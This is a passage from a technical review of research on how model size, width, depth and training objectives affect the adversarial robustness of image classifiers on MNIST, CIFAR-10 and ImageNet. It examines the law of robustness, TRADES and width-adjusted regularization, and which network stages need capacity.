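$$N\exp\!\Big(-\frac{nd}{L^2}\Big)=\exp\!\Big(\log N-\frac{nd}{L^2}\Big).$$

If each parameter is rounded to a fine grid, a model with p parameters can represent only a finite number N of functions, with log N roughly proportional to p. A fit is then likely only if p is at least of order nd/L², which rearranges to the bound on L.

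Later work weakens some of the assumptions. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes the limit on the size of the weights for two-layer ReLU networks, but its bound is weaker by one logarithmic factor. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers a wider range of input distributions, functions with several outputs, and training examples that depend on one another. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops isoperimetry altogether and gives a much weaker bound for general distributions. This bound is of order n^(1/d) and does not involve the number of parameters. For MNIST, n^(1/d) is 60,000^(1/784), or about 1.01.

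### Applying the law to MNIST

MNIST has nd = 60,000 × 784, or about 47 million. The square root in the law then falls with size as follows:

| Parameters p | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|
| 735,000 | 8 |
| 2,940,000 | 4 |
| 11,760,000 | 2 |
| 47,040,000 | 1 |

Quadrupling the parameters halves the bound. For the robust digit network with 3.27 million weights, the square root is about 3.8, but the network's Lipschitz constant could be smaller than that. One version of the theorem also divides by 10,000 inside the square root, which alone makes the bound 100 times smaller. The bound also depends on the noise level, how far the training error falls below it, and the constant c, and nobody knows these values for MNIST.

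The number of pixels may also be the wrong dimension to use, because digits vary in far fewer ways than 784 independent pixels could. Bubeck and Sellke used an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which puts nd between about one million and ten million. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. Bubeck and Sellke consider this a fair match but call the comparison highly speculative. The law applies to perturbations measured by Euclidean length, whereas these networks faced ℓ∞ attacks.

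Bubeck and Sellke's estimate for ImageNet depends even more on the choice of effective dimension. Assuming an effective dimension of around a thousand or more, they suggested that robust ImageNet models might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, when the largest robust networks of the time had up to about one billion. But they also cite a measurement of about 40, which with 14 million images gives only 560 million parameters. The law therefore cannot establish whether those networks were too small.

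Idle weights do not help a network satisfy the law, because Bubeck and Sellke proved a version in which only the non-zero weights count, up to a logarithmic factor. Excluding the digit network's idle weights would raise its bound by less than 1%, because nearly all its weights are in the fully connected layer.

### What the law leaves open

Under the law, having enough parameters is necessary but does not guarantee a smooth or robust network. Bubeck and Sellke show that n(d + 1) parameters are enough to fit the training data smoothly for suitable inputs, but their construction stores every training example and places a smooth bump around it. Its output is zero far from all the training examples, so it can be robust on the training set but useless on new images.

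The condition also applies only to functions whose training error is below the level of the label noise. A small network with higher training error can be smooth without contradicting the law. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training early could therefore avoid the need for a large model.

The law also doesn't imply that training finds a smooth function when one exists. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested this on artificial data in which the classes alternated along each coordinate, much like the zigzag row, with a simpler pattern on some coordinates than on others. Adversarially trained fully connected networks relied only on the simple coordinates while the perturbation budget was small. When the budget was too large for those coordinates alone to suffice, the networks should have combined them with the complex ones, but their accuracy was 50%, no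 better than guessing. Training difficulty probably also explains why the small digit network of Ye and colleagues failed, because their pruned network was robust even though it had the same architecture and therefore the same bound under the law.

Applying the law to classifiers raises another problem, because multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten leaves its decisions unchanged but makes its Lipschitz constant ten times as large. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) therefore used the average distance from an input to the decision boundary instead. Under isoperimetry and some further conditions, a classifier whose training error is below the lowest true error its model can achieve has an average distance of at most about √(p/(nd)) when d is large. A large average distance therefore again requires p to be of order nd. This is still not a bound on robust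 accuracy, because many images can lie close to the boundary even when the average distance is large.

### From training data to robust test accuracy

Bubeck and Sellke left the connection between their law and robust accuracy on new data as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, took up this problem using squared error. Let R̂ be the error on unaltered training data, and let ε now be a Euclidean budget. An attack can change the output by at most Lε, so the robust training error is at most (√R̂ + Lε)². The robust test error cannot be lower than the noise level σ². The gap between the two is therefore at least

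$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\varepsilon\big)^2.$$

For example, let σ² = 0.04, R̂ = 0.01 and Lε = 0.05. The robust training error is then at most 0.0225 and the robust test error is at least 0.04, so the gap is at least 0.0175. Fitting noise causes this gap, even when the function is smooth.

More and colleagues then derived lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant from such gaps. For all smooth functions together, the bound remained of order n^(1/d), as in the earlier result without isoperimetry. For functions with a small robust loss, the bound also depended on the perturbation budget and on how small that loss was. Neither bound involves the number of parameters, which enters only with an additional assumption such as isoperimetry. Their work connects smoothness to robust generalisation, but does not show that a larger network will have higher robust test accuracy. They report no experiments.

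### A model in which extra parameters hurt

*The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) analyses a model simple enough to calculate its robust test error exactly. The model is a two-layer network whose first-layer weights are random and fixed, so adversarial training adjusts only the output weights. The network has to predict a number that is a linear function of the input plus noise. The analysis lets the numbers of parameters, training examples and input dimensions grow in proportion to one another.

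Extra parameters often raised the test error under attack, whereas without an attacker the error was lowest with infinitely many parameters. For weak attacks on data without noise, the best network had somewhat more parameters than training examples, and larger ones did worse. For strong attacks, with a Euclidean budget of 1 or more, the error rose with size, peaked when there were more parameters than examples, and then fell, but no network did better than always predicting zero. Simulations with 100 input dimensions and 300 training examples closely matched the theory.

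The failure under strong attacks is less surprising than it sounds, because in this model a perturbation of length 1 can change the true linear rule's output by 1, the standard deviation of the quantity it predicts. Without noise, the true rule's average squared error under such an attack exactly equals that of always predicting zero. The results for weaker attacks are better evidence that size itself can do harm.

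These results do not contradict the law of robustness. The law gives the size a network needs to fit noisy data smoothly, while Hassani and Javanmard ask which size gives the lowest robust test error, and question whether fitting the training data closely helps at all. A smaller network that fits the training data less closely may have a smaller Lipschitz constant. Their model also leaves out much of what a convolutional network can do with extra capacity. The model's first layer is not trained, so extra units only add random features, which training cannot turn into threshold filters.

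## Do wider networks become more robust?

Wider networks are usually more robust, but each increase in width helps less than the last. On CIFAR-10, using five times the standard number of channels raises robust accuracy by roughly five to eight points, and doubling the width again adds two points at most. The gain from that doubling depends partly on the training objective, because a setting that suits a narrow network can be too weak for a wide one.

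### Early evidence

In an early test, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, varied only the width of Inception v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet. They multiplied the number of filters in every convolution by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which multiplies the number of weights by roughly 0.25 to 4. They trained each version with and without adversarial examples. Clean accuracy also rose with size, so they measured robustness by dividing accuracy on attacked images by accuracy on clean ones. Without adversarial training, this ratio was highest at an intermediate size. With adversarial training, it kept rising with size and came close to 1 for one-step attacks at twice the usual width.

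However, the training used only one-step attacks and gave almost no protection against stronger ones. At the normal width and a budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained network classified 74.5% of images correctly under a one-step attack. Under an attack with many small steps, its accuracy was 3.0%, barely better than the 1.8% of an ordinary network. Kurakin and colleagues found that the ratio generally rose with width under many-step attacks too, but it never came near 1. They also tried training on many-step attacks but saw no benefit, and suggested that a much larger model might be needed.

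Mądry and colleagues did get a benefit from training on many-step attacks, and they also varied the size of the network. For MNIST, they started with 2 filters in the first convolution, 4 in the second and 64 fully connected units, and kept doubling all three numbers. With the 5 × 5 filters of their released code, the networks have these sizes:

| Doublings | First-layer filters | Second-layer channels | Fully connected units | Weights |
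|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 64 | 13,434 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 128 | 52,356 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 256 | 206,664 |
| 3 | 16 | 32 | 512 | 821,136 |
| 4 | 32 | 64 | 1,024 | 3,273,504 |

Doubling the smallest network's width four times gives the network in which 29 first-layer filters were idle. The smallest network could learn unaltered digits, but after PGD training it gave every digit the same label. Ye and colleagues later found this too. A network that ignores the image and assigns each of the ten digits a probability of 10% has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, which no attack can raise. If every useful rule that a small network finds has a higher worst-case loss than that, training favours the constant answer.

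Bubeck and Sellke compared the jump in robust accuracy at about 200,000 parameters with their law. That jump corresponds to the network with eight first-layer filters, more than the three a finished network uses. But the experiment cannot establish that the number of filters caused the jump, because the fully connected layer also had sixteen times as many weights as in the smallest network.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a simple residual network with one ten times as wide, both trained with PGD. The simple network reached 79.4% clean accuracy and 43.7% robust accuracy under a twenty-step attack, and the wide one reached 87.3% and 45.8%. The wide network had nearly a hundred times as many weights, but it gained only 2.1 points of robust accuracy, compared with 7.9 points of clean accuracy. The share of correct predictions that survived the attack fell from 55.0% to 52.5%, so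 the wide network was less robust by this ratio, which Kurakin and colleagues used.

Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 points in the simple network but only 7.9 in the wide one. When attackers had no access to the network and built their attack on a separately trained copy instead, the simple network was 57.7% accurate and the wide one 64.2%.

### Splitting robust accuracy in two

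In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) investigated why extra width improves robust accuracy so little. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly and no permitted perturbation changes the predicted class. Clean accuracy measures the first condition. To measure the second, they introduced perturbation stability, the share of images whose predicted class stays the same under attack, whether or not that class is correct.

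One of their networks, a WRN-34-10, classified about 85 of every 100 test images correctly without an attack, and 54 of those stayed correct under attack. Of the other 15 images, 13 kept the same wrong label under attack. The robust accuracy was therefore 54%, and the perturbation stability, the share of images whose label did not change, was 67%.

Wu and colleagues argue that the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is actually between clean accuracy and perturbation stability. A network that gives every image the same label, as the small digit network does, is perfectly stable but useless. It loses this stability as it learns to tell images apart. In their experiments, stability fell over the course of training while clean accuracy rose. They also found that when robust accuracy on test images dropped late in training, falling stability was the main cause.

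The balance between the two depends on the training objective, which they write as

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i)-L(\theta,x_i,y_i)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the loss on the unaltered image. The second is the largest increase in loss that an attack can cause, multiplied by a weight λ. With λ = 0 this is ordinary training, and with λ = 1 the clean losses cancel, leaving the objective of Mądry and colleagues. Suppose an image has a clean loss of 0.5 and the strongest attack raises it to 1.5. The image contributes 1.5 to the total at λ = 1 and 2.5 at λ = 2, so a larger λ penalizes unstable predictions more.

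Most of the experiments used TRADES, a common variant in which the second term measures how far an attack shifts the network's predicted probabilities. Its λ is on a different scale and is usually set to 6. Earlier researchers had chosen that value using a ResNet-18 and then applied it to much wider networks.

### Wider networks with the same λ

Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 at 1, 5 and 10 times the standard width. They tried six values of λ, repeated each experiment three times, and tested with twenty-step PGD at a budget of 8/255. For each width, the table gives results for the usual λ and for the λ with the highest robust accuracy. The last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, calculated from their figures.

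| Network | λ | Clean accuracy | Perturbation stability | Robust accuracy | Correct predictions that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-1 | 6 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% | 62.7% |
| WRN-34-5 | 6 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% | 64.5% |
| WRN-34-10 | 6 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% | 63.8% |
| WRN-34-1 | 9 | 73.78% | 71.92% | 48.01% | 65.1% |
| WRN-34-5 | 12 | 81.59% | 72.00% | 55.61% | 68.2% |
| WRN-34-10 | 18 | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% | 68.6% |

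At λ = 6, perturbation stability fell as the networks became wider. Robust accuracy rose by 6.6 points from width 1 to width 5, then fell by 0.3, which is within the variation between runs. The second term of the objective was also larger in the WRN-34-10 than in the WRN-34-1 during training, so overfitting alone does not explain the fall in stability. Wu and colleagues conclude that wider networks are more vulnerable to perturbations.

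The last column, however, shows that correct predictions were slightly more likely to survive the attack in the WRN-34-10 than in the WRN-34-1 at all six values of λ. Stability still fell because the wider network misclassified fewer clean images, and wrong predictions rarely change under this attack. At λ = 6, between 87% and 91% of wrong predictions kept their class, probably because PGD is designed to raise the loss for the correct label, which doesn't require changing the class of an image that is already misclassified. If the WRN-34-10 had made as many mistakes as the WRN-34-1, its stability would have been about 69.2%, almost the same as the narrow network's 69.3%. This suggests that, for TRADES, most of the fall in stability from width 1 to width 10 comes from better clean accuracy.

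Results with the original training objective of Mądry and colleagues support Wu and colleagues better. With λ = 1, the share of correct predictions that stayed correct under attack fell from 62.1% at width 1 to 59.3% at width 5 and 58.5% at width 10. This matches the fall in the 2017 comparison. Robust accuracy still rose from 48.0% at width 1 to 50.9% at width 5, then dropped slightly to 50.1% at width 10.

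Other attacks also weaken the claim that too much width lowers robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues tested their TRADES networks with C&W, an attack with a different loss function, and with two of the four attacks in AutoAttack: FAB, the search for the smallest successful perturbation, and Square, the gradient-free search. These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 for the two wider networks:

| Network | λ | PGD | C&W | FAB | Square |
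|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-5 | 6 | 54.50% | 53.14% | 52.13% | 56.79% |
| WRN-34-10 | 6 | 54.23% | 54.02% | 52.68% | 57.64% |
| WRN-34-5 | 12 | 55.56% | 53.28% | 52.55% | 56.88% |
| WRN-34-10 | 18 | 56.29% | 54.57% | 54.06% | 58.04% |

Doubling the width without changing λ probably helped a little. With λ = 6, the wider network did worse only under PGD. It led by half a point under FAB, which fooled these networks most often and so gives the tightest upper bound on robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the wider network was also slightly behind under PGD and ahead under the other three attacks.

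### Width and the local Lipschitz constant

Wu and colleagues explain the lower stability of wide networks through the local Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which the loss changes anywhere within the budget. If this constant is K, then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-L(\theta,x,y)\big)\le\varepsilon K.$$

With K = 10 and a budget of 8/255, for example, an attack can raise the loss by at most 0.31. In a fully connected ReLU network with H layers of m units each, K is provably at most of order √(mH). Making the network ten times as wide raises this limit by a factor of about 3.2.

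They interpret the result as showing that the constant itself grows with the square root of the width. But the result is only an upper bound, so a wide network's actual constant could be far lower. The proof also assumes that the first and last layers are fixed and that the other weights stay very close to their random starting values. Real adversarial training can move weights much further, as it did in the first layer of the digit network.

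The perturbations in the proof also have to be extremely small. It requires the Euclidean budget ε to be below

$$\frac{c}{H^6(\log m)^3},$$

where c is a small constant. For ten layers of 640 units, this is c divided by about 270 million.

The measurements are more persuasive than the proof. The steepest gradient that a ten-step attack encountered on each batch of training images was generally larger for wider networks throughout training. But this difference could partly reflect more confident predictions, since larger scores can also make the loss steeper.

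A tighter analysis gives a different answer for very wide networks. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, studied how much a small random perturbation changes a network's output on average. They also call this perturbation stability, although a larger value in their definition means a less robust network. For a standard choice of starting weights and o outputs, their upper bound on the change per unit of perturbation is of order

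$$\sqrt{\frac{H^3m}{o}}\;e^{-m/H^3}+1 .$$

The square root grows with the width m, but the exponential eventually shrinks much faster. For four layers and ten outputs, ignoring constants, the expression rises from 8.9 at width 16 to 9.7 at width 32, then falls to 1.7 at width 256 and 1.0 at width 1,024. So extra width makes the bound worse at first, then better, and finally has no effect.

Zhu and colleagues found the same rise and fall in fully connected MNIST networks with between 16 and 16,384 units per layer. They also analysed two-layer networks whose weights move far from their starting values, and found that greater width improved average robustness early in training. This work undermines the idea that width must make networks less stable, but it doesn't establish that width helps against attacks, because average robustness concerns random perturbations, which are usually much less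 harmful than the worst one of the same size, and the networks did not train on adversarial examples.

### Raising λ with width

Wu and colleagues proposed using a larger λ for wider networks to counter their lower stability. The best values in their TRADES experiments were 9, 12 and 18 for widths 1, 5 and 10. At these values, all three networks had a perturbation stability of about 72%. Raising λ from 6 to 18 increased the robust accuracy of the WRN-34-10 from 54.18% to 56.43%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 84.90% to 82.21%. With the best λ for each width, doubling the width from 5 to 10 raised robust accuracy by 0.8 points instead of lowering it by 0.3.

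Finding the best λ by trial and error is expensive because each value requires a full training run. Wu and colleagues therefore developed Width Adjusted Regularization (WAR), which adjusts λ during training. They first find the best λ for a thin network and record ζ, the ratio of its clean loss to the second term of the objective at the end of training. A wider network starts with λ = 0 and then updates it after every batch:

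$$\lambda_t=\max\Big(0,\ \lambda_{t-1}+0.1\Big(\zeta-\frac{\text{clean loss}}{\text{increase under attack}}\Big)\Big).$$

In the example, the thin network had half the standard width, and its ζ was 30. If the ratio in a wide network is only 25, attacks are raising the loss too much relative to the clean loss, so λ goes up by 0.5; if the ratio is above 30, λ goes down. For the WRN-34-10, this procedure gave λ = 16.43 and 56.46% robust accuracy, about the same as the best result of the manual search. It took 50 GPU hours, including tuning the thin network, compared with 192 for the manual search.

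The improvement held under AutoAttack but was smaller. The WRN-34-10 trained with WAR scored 54.73%, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES model. Not all of this gain can be attributed to λ, because Wu and colleagues took the baseline from a public leaderboard and trained their own models with a different learning-rate schedule, designed to prevent overfitting.

The results for the original objective are harder to interpret. The WRN-34-5 had higher robust accuracy than the WRN-34-10 at four of the five values of λ. The wider network led only at λ = 2, the largest value tested, with 55.78% against 54.10%. That result fits poorly with the one at λ = 1.75. Between the two settings, the wider network's robust accuracy rose by 2.1 points while its clean accuracy and stability barely changed. For this to happen, many wrong predictions that had been stable must have become unstable, which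 didn't happen at any other setting. Repeating this experiment with larger values of λ would show whether the gain from extra width is real for this objective.

Retuning λ also matters less in some other settings. In a DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, and the growth rate sets how many channels each layer adds. Raising the growth rate from 12 to 64 increased accuracy under FAB from 40.07% to 51.74% at λ = 6. Doubling λ then added only 0.36 points, and tripling it gave no gain over λ = 6. When Wu and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 with a method that perturbs the weights as well as the images, doubling λ raised robust accuracy by 0.33 points but lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points. Tripling λ made both worse than at λ = 6.

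Width therefore helps even when the objective is not retuned. With TRADES, going from width 1 to width 5 gained 6.6 points at a fixed λ and 7.6 points when each network had its best λ. Retuning matters more when the width is then doubled, because the gain is so small that a poor choice of λ can hide it.

Wu and colleagues also compare two networks of the same depth but different widths, both trained with WAR and additional unlabelled images. Under AutoAttack, the WRN-28-10 scored 60.02%, and the WRN-28-20, with about four times as many parameters, scored 61.84%. WAR may have chosen a different λ for each network, so the comparison shows how much width can help when the training objective adapts to it.

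### Other comparisons of width

*Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) multiplied all the widths of a 34-layer network, whose last stage was relatively narrow, by factors from 0.25 to 2. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with width, but the gains again became smaller, in this case above a factor of 1.5. The paper measured robustness with twenty-step PGD, so some of the gains at the largest widths could disappear under a stronger attack. At half width, the network had a tenth of the parameters of a standard WRN-34-10 and was still more robust, which shows how much the benefit of width depends on which layers are wide.

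*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports results on larger photographs for ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50-2, using ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The wide version has the same number of layers but twice as many channels in the middle of each block, which raises the parameter count from 25.6 million to 68.9 million.

| Training budget | Robust accuracy, ResNet-50 | Robust accuracy, Wide ResNet-50-2 |
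|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 73.60% | 74.88% |
| 0.5 | 68.44% | 72.40% |
| 1 | 60.86% | 63.98% |
| 3 | 47.54% | 46.56% |

The wide network scored one to four points higher at the three smaller budgets and slightly lower at the largest. The geometric argument for capacity implies the opposite trend, in which extra parameters help more as the budget grows. The wide network may have needed different training settings at the largest budget, or something other than size may have been limiting both networks.

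Two papers from 2026 add a little evidence. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* reports that a WRN-28-10 was slightly more robust than a ResNet-18 after TRADES training on CIFAR-10, but the networks differ in depth as well as width. *Concave Certificates* varied the width of the fully connected layer in the same kind of MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had inspected, using only 1,000 training images. After adversarial training, the gap between training and test accuracy did not grow sharply with width. This is evidence against the worry that wide robust networks simply memorise more, at least for digits, but it does not show that robust accuracy on new images improved.

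Other changes to a network can improve robustness more than extra width does. In the ImageNet100 comparison, a DenseNet-161 with 25.0 million parameters beat the Wide ResNet-50-2 at every budget, by 2.8 to 7.7 points. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) redesigned the blocks of a residual network while keeping its size at about 270 million parameters. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under twenty-step PGD from 56.78% to 60.48%, a larger gain than Wu and colleagues got by quadrupling the number of parameters.

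A wider network also takes more computation to train, and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that an earlier record-holding model was too large for the computation spent on training it. Even when there is enough computation to train more parameters, extra width may not be the best way to use them. Huang and colleagues found that deep, narrow residual networks were more robust than wide, shallow ones that needed the same amount of computation.

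## Do deeper networks become more robust, and which layers need the capacity?

Deeper adversarially trained networks are usually more robust, and on ImageNet extra depth keeps helping them after it has stopped helping networks trained in the ordinary way. Where the capacity goes also matters. In a wide residual network for CIFAR-10, the first two stages need their capacity. The last stage holds three quarters of the weights, but researchers found that removing most of them before training left the network at least as robust as the full version. Later researchers favour deeper, narrower networks than the standard designs, although some of the improvement they report comes from other changes.

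### Very deep networks on ImageNet

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained residual networks with 152 to 638 layers on ImageNet, adding blocks to increase depth. Their training attack took 30 steps, could change each pixel by up to 16/255, and tried to make the network choose a randomly chosen wrong class. The test attack had the same pixel limit and goal but took 2,000 steps. The last column shows robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

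| Layers | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct predictions that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | 62.1% | 42.2% | 68.0% |
| 200 | 63.5% | 43.8% | 69.0% |
| 338 | 65.4% | 44.6% | 68.2% |
| 518 | 66.7% | 46.2% | 69.3% |
| 638 | 67.2% | 46.7% | 69.5% |

(Xie and Yuille's text reports a clean accuracy of 68.7% for the deepest network, but their table reports 67.2%.) These robust accuracies are high for such a large perturbation budget because the attacker must make the network predict one particular class, which is harder than making it predict any wrong class.

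Each doubling of depth added about two points of robust accuracy. With ordinary training, going from 152 to 338 layers raised clean accuracy by only 0.5 points, and the gains levelled off after 200 layers. Xie and Yuille conclude that even a 152-layer network is too shallow to fit attacked images well. The last column barely rises, which supports this reading. About three quarters of the gain in robust accuracy came from recognising more images before any attack, and a quarter from misclassifying fewer of them under attack.

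Extra layers have less to contribute on CIFAR-10, where Cianfarani and colleagues found that networks can already fit their attacked training images almost perfectly. Shihua Huang and colleagues, who redesigned the residual block, tested standard networks trained with TRADES against AutoAttack. A WRN-28-10 scored 51.66%, and a WRN-70-16, which is deeper and wider and has seven times as many parameters, scored 52.80%.

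Depth also mattered less than two changes to training in Xie and Yuille's own experiments, where more than doubling the depth added 2.4 points to robust accuracy. Leaving unaltered images out of the training batches raised the robust accuracy of the 152-layer network from 20.9% to 39.2%. TheRSecond change involved batch normalisation, which rescales each channel by the mean and variance of the current batch during training, but by stored averages during testing. Switching to the stored averages for the last ten epochs of training raised robust accuracy further, to 42.2%.

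*Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) compares depth with other ways of enlarging an ImageNet network. A 50-layer network with ReLU had a robust accuracy of 33.0%. A 152-layer version reached 39.4%, a wider 50-layer version 36.7%, and the original network with larger input images 36.9%. All three changes together raised accuracy to 46.3%, a gain nearly as large as the three separate gains combined. Depth helped most, but the three changes differ in how many parameters and how much computation they add, so depth is not necessarily the most efficient choice.

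### Changing one stage at a time

In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Hanxun Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) asked which parts of a network should have the capacity. They started with a WRN-34-10, which has five blocks and a widening factor of 10 in every stage. They trained and tested on CIFAR-10, using ten-step PGD for training and twenty-step PGD for testing, both with a budget of 8/255.

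For depth, they gave each stage 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks and trained all 125 combinations. The standard network ranked 45th in robustness. Some networks with more than 80 million parameters were less robust than some with 20 million, and among those with about 20 million, robustness varied by about six points depending on the depths chosen. The five best networks had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The two best had nine blocks in the first stage, and the four best had seven or nine in the second.

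They then changed one stage at a time. Removing blocks from either of the first two stages lowered robust accuracy, while removing them from the last stage raised it. Similarly, narrowing the first or second stage lowered robust accuracy until its widening factor reached 4, and a further cut to 2 made little difference. Narrowing the last stage helped until its factor reached 4, but a factor of 2 was too narrow.

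| Network | Blocks per stage | Widening factors | Parameters (millions) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard WRN-34-10 | 5, 5, 5 | 10, 10, 10 | 46.2 | about 52% |
| Best depth setting | 9, 7, 1 | 10, 10, 10 | 22.19 | about 54% |
| Best width setting | 5, 5, 5 | 10, 10, 4 | 17.05 | 54–55% |
| No last stage | 5, 5, 0 | 10, 10, none | 10.9 | about 50% |

The sizes of the first and last networks are calculated from their layer dimensions. For the best width setting, Hanxun Huang and colleagues report about 54% in the text and 54.99% in a table. Using the higher figure, the first six million weights in the last stage add about five percentage points, and the next 29 million subtract three. This comparison is rough because removing the entire stage also removes one of the steps that halve the image's resolution.

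Hanxun Huang and colleagues tried 25 combinations of the best depths and the best widths, and none beat the simple 10-10-4 setting. A network whose last stage had a single block and a widening factor of 2 still matched the standard network, at about 52%, with 70% fewer parameters.

Differences in computation do not explain these results. In a wide residual network, each stage has four times as many weights per block as the one before but applies them at a quarter as many positions, so a block needs about the same computation in every stage. The 9-7-1 network has 17 blocks instead of 15, so it needs about 13% more computation than the standard network, despite having half the parameters. The 10-10-4 network needs roughly a quarter less than the standard network.

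### How large is the gain under stronger attacks?

The gains are smaller under AutoAttack. Hanxun Huang and colleagues did not report an AutoAttack score for the 10-10-4 network, but they applied the same rule to other designs. In VGG-11, an 11-layer relative of VGG-16, narrowing the last stage cut the parameters from 9.23 to 5.83 million and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 39.84% to 40.65%. In DenseNet-121, the same change cut the parameters from 6.96 to 6.00 million and raised accuracy from 50.34% to 50.54%. They also report a gain for a third design, but its AutoAttack scores after narrowing match the narrowed DenseNet's to two decimals, which looks like a copying error.

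They also doubled all the widths of the 10-10-4 network to make WRN-34-R, which has 68.12 million parameters, and compared it with WRN-34-12, which has 66.46 million. Under PGD, WRN-34-R led by 2.3 points with the original training objective. Under AutoAttack, it led by 0.9 points with that objective and 1.6 with TRADES. Shihua Huang and colleagues repeated the TRADES comparison and found a lead of 1.3 points. They also found that WRN-34-R uses about twice the computation, 19.1 billion operations per image compared with 9.6 billion for WRN-34-12. Because of that difference, this comparison shows less about where capacity belongs than the comparisons between smaller networks do.

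The evidence that most of the last stage is dispensable is therefore stronger than the evidence that removing it helps.

### Why might a smaller last stage help?

Hanxun Huang and colleagues explain their results through the Lipschitz constant. For a fully connected network with n layers, where layer j has h_j units and its weights are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ_j, they prove that the expected constant is at most

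$$\prod_{j=1}^{n}\big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j .$$

The bound grows with width, and exponentially with depth if each factor exceeds 1. A similar bound holds for convolutions. On this account, extra capacity helps a network learn attacked images but also lets perturbations grow, and the last stage is the best place to cut capacity because it is closest to the output.

The bound alone is weak support. The usual initial weights for ReLU networks have a standard deviation of about √(2/h), which shrinks as the layer gets wider. For layers of equal width, each factor in the product therefore starts at 2√h × √(2/h), or about 2.8, whatever the width. The bound also doesn't explain why narrowing the last stage would be better than narrowing another, because narrowing any stage would lower it.

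Hanxun Huang and colleagues estimated a Lipschitz constant by dividing the change in the output under a PGD attack by the size of the perturbation, then averaging over the test images. Narrowing the last stage lowered this estimate for the whole network and raised perturbation stability. Narrowing the first stage lowered it within that stage but not for the whole network. Narrowing the second stage lowered it both within that stage and for the whole network, yet robust accuracy did not improve. So a smaller Lipschitz constant is not enough to improve robust accuracy. The estimate also depends on the scale of the network's scores.

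Overfitting is another possible explanation, because Cianfarani and colleagues traced it to the later layers. If a large last stage does harm by memorising the training set, a narrower one should lose less robust accuracy late in training. Hanxun Huang and colleagues did not present this as a test, but they report AutoAttack accuracy both at the best point in training and at the end:

| Network and training | Best point | End of training | Loss in points |
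|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 39.84% | 37.21% | 2.63 |
| VGG-11, narrow last stage | 40.65% | 38.44% | 2.21 |
| DenseNet-121 | 50.34% | 47.16% | 3.18 |
| DenseNet-121, narrow last stage | 50.54% | 47.75% | 2.79 |
| WRN-34-12, original objective | 49.18% | 46.06% | 3.12 |
| WRN-34-R, original objective | 50.03% | 46.75% | 3.28 |
| WRN-34-12, TRADES | 51.83% | 48.48% | 3.35 |
| WRN-34-R, TRADES | 53.46% | 50.90% | 2.56 |

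In three of the four pairs, the loss was 0.4 to 0.8 points smaller with a narrow last stage. Late overfitting probably explains some of the benefit, but it cannot explain all of it, because the networks with a narrow last stage already led at the best point. Extra depth also does not necessarily make overfitting worse. In *Concave Certificates*, neither extra width nor going from two to six layers sharply increased the gap between training and test accuracy on digits.

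### Was the capacity in the last stage unused?

The weights in the last stage of a WRN-34-10 are surplus, but calling them unused would be misleading. Gavrikov and Keuper found some near-zero filters in the deepest layers of robust CIFAR-10 models. But removing the extra weights raised robust accuracy under PGD by two or three points, and it should have made no difference if they were all idle. A trained network can also depend heavily on its last stage. In the ResNet-18 that Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested, a small change to one layer in that stage destroyed nearly all the robust accuracy.

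This surplus also differs from the redundancy that pruning reveals. The digit classifier of Ye and colleagues needed its extra filters during training and could lose them only as training went on, whereas the 10-10-4 network trained successfully without ever having the extra channels. On CIFAR-10, then, not every stage of the network has to be large during training.

ImageNet networks seem to benefit from more filters in the first layer, where the robust digit network had left 29 of 32 idle. In *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) varied the number of first-layer filters in a ResNet-50. Increasing it from 32 to 64 raised robust accuracy by 0.7 points, and increasing it from 64 to 96 added another 1.65. Each step added fewer than 10,000 parameters. These filters are 7 × 7 and cover three colour channels, so they can differ from one another in many more ways than single-pixel filters on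 a greyscale digit.

### Rules for dividing depth and width

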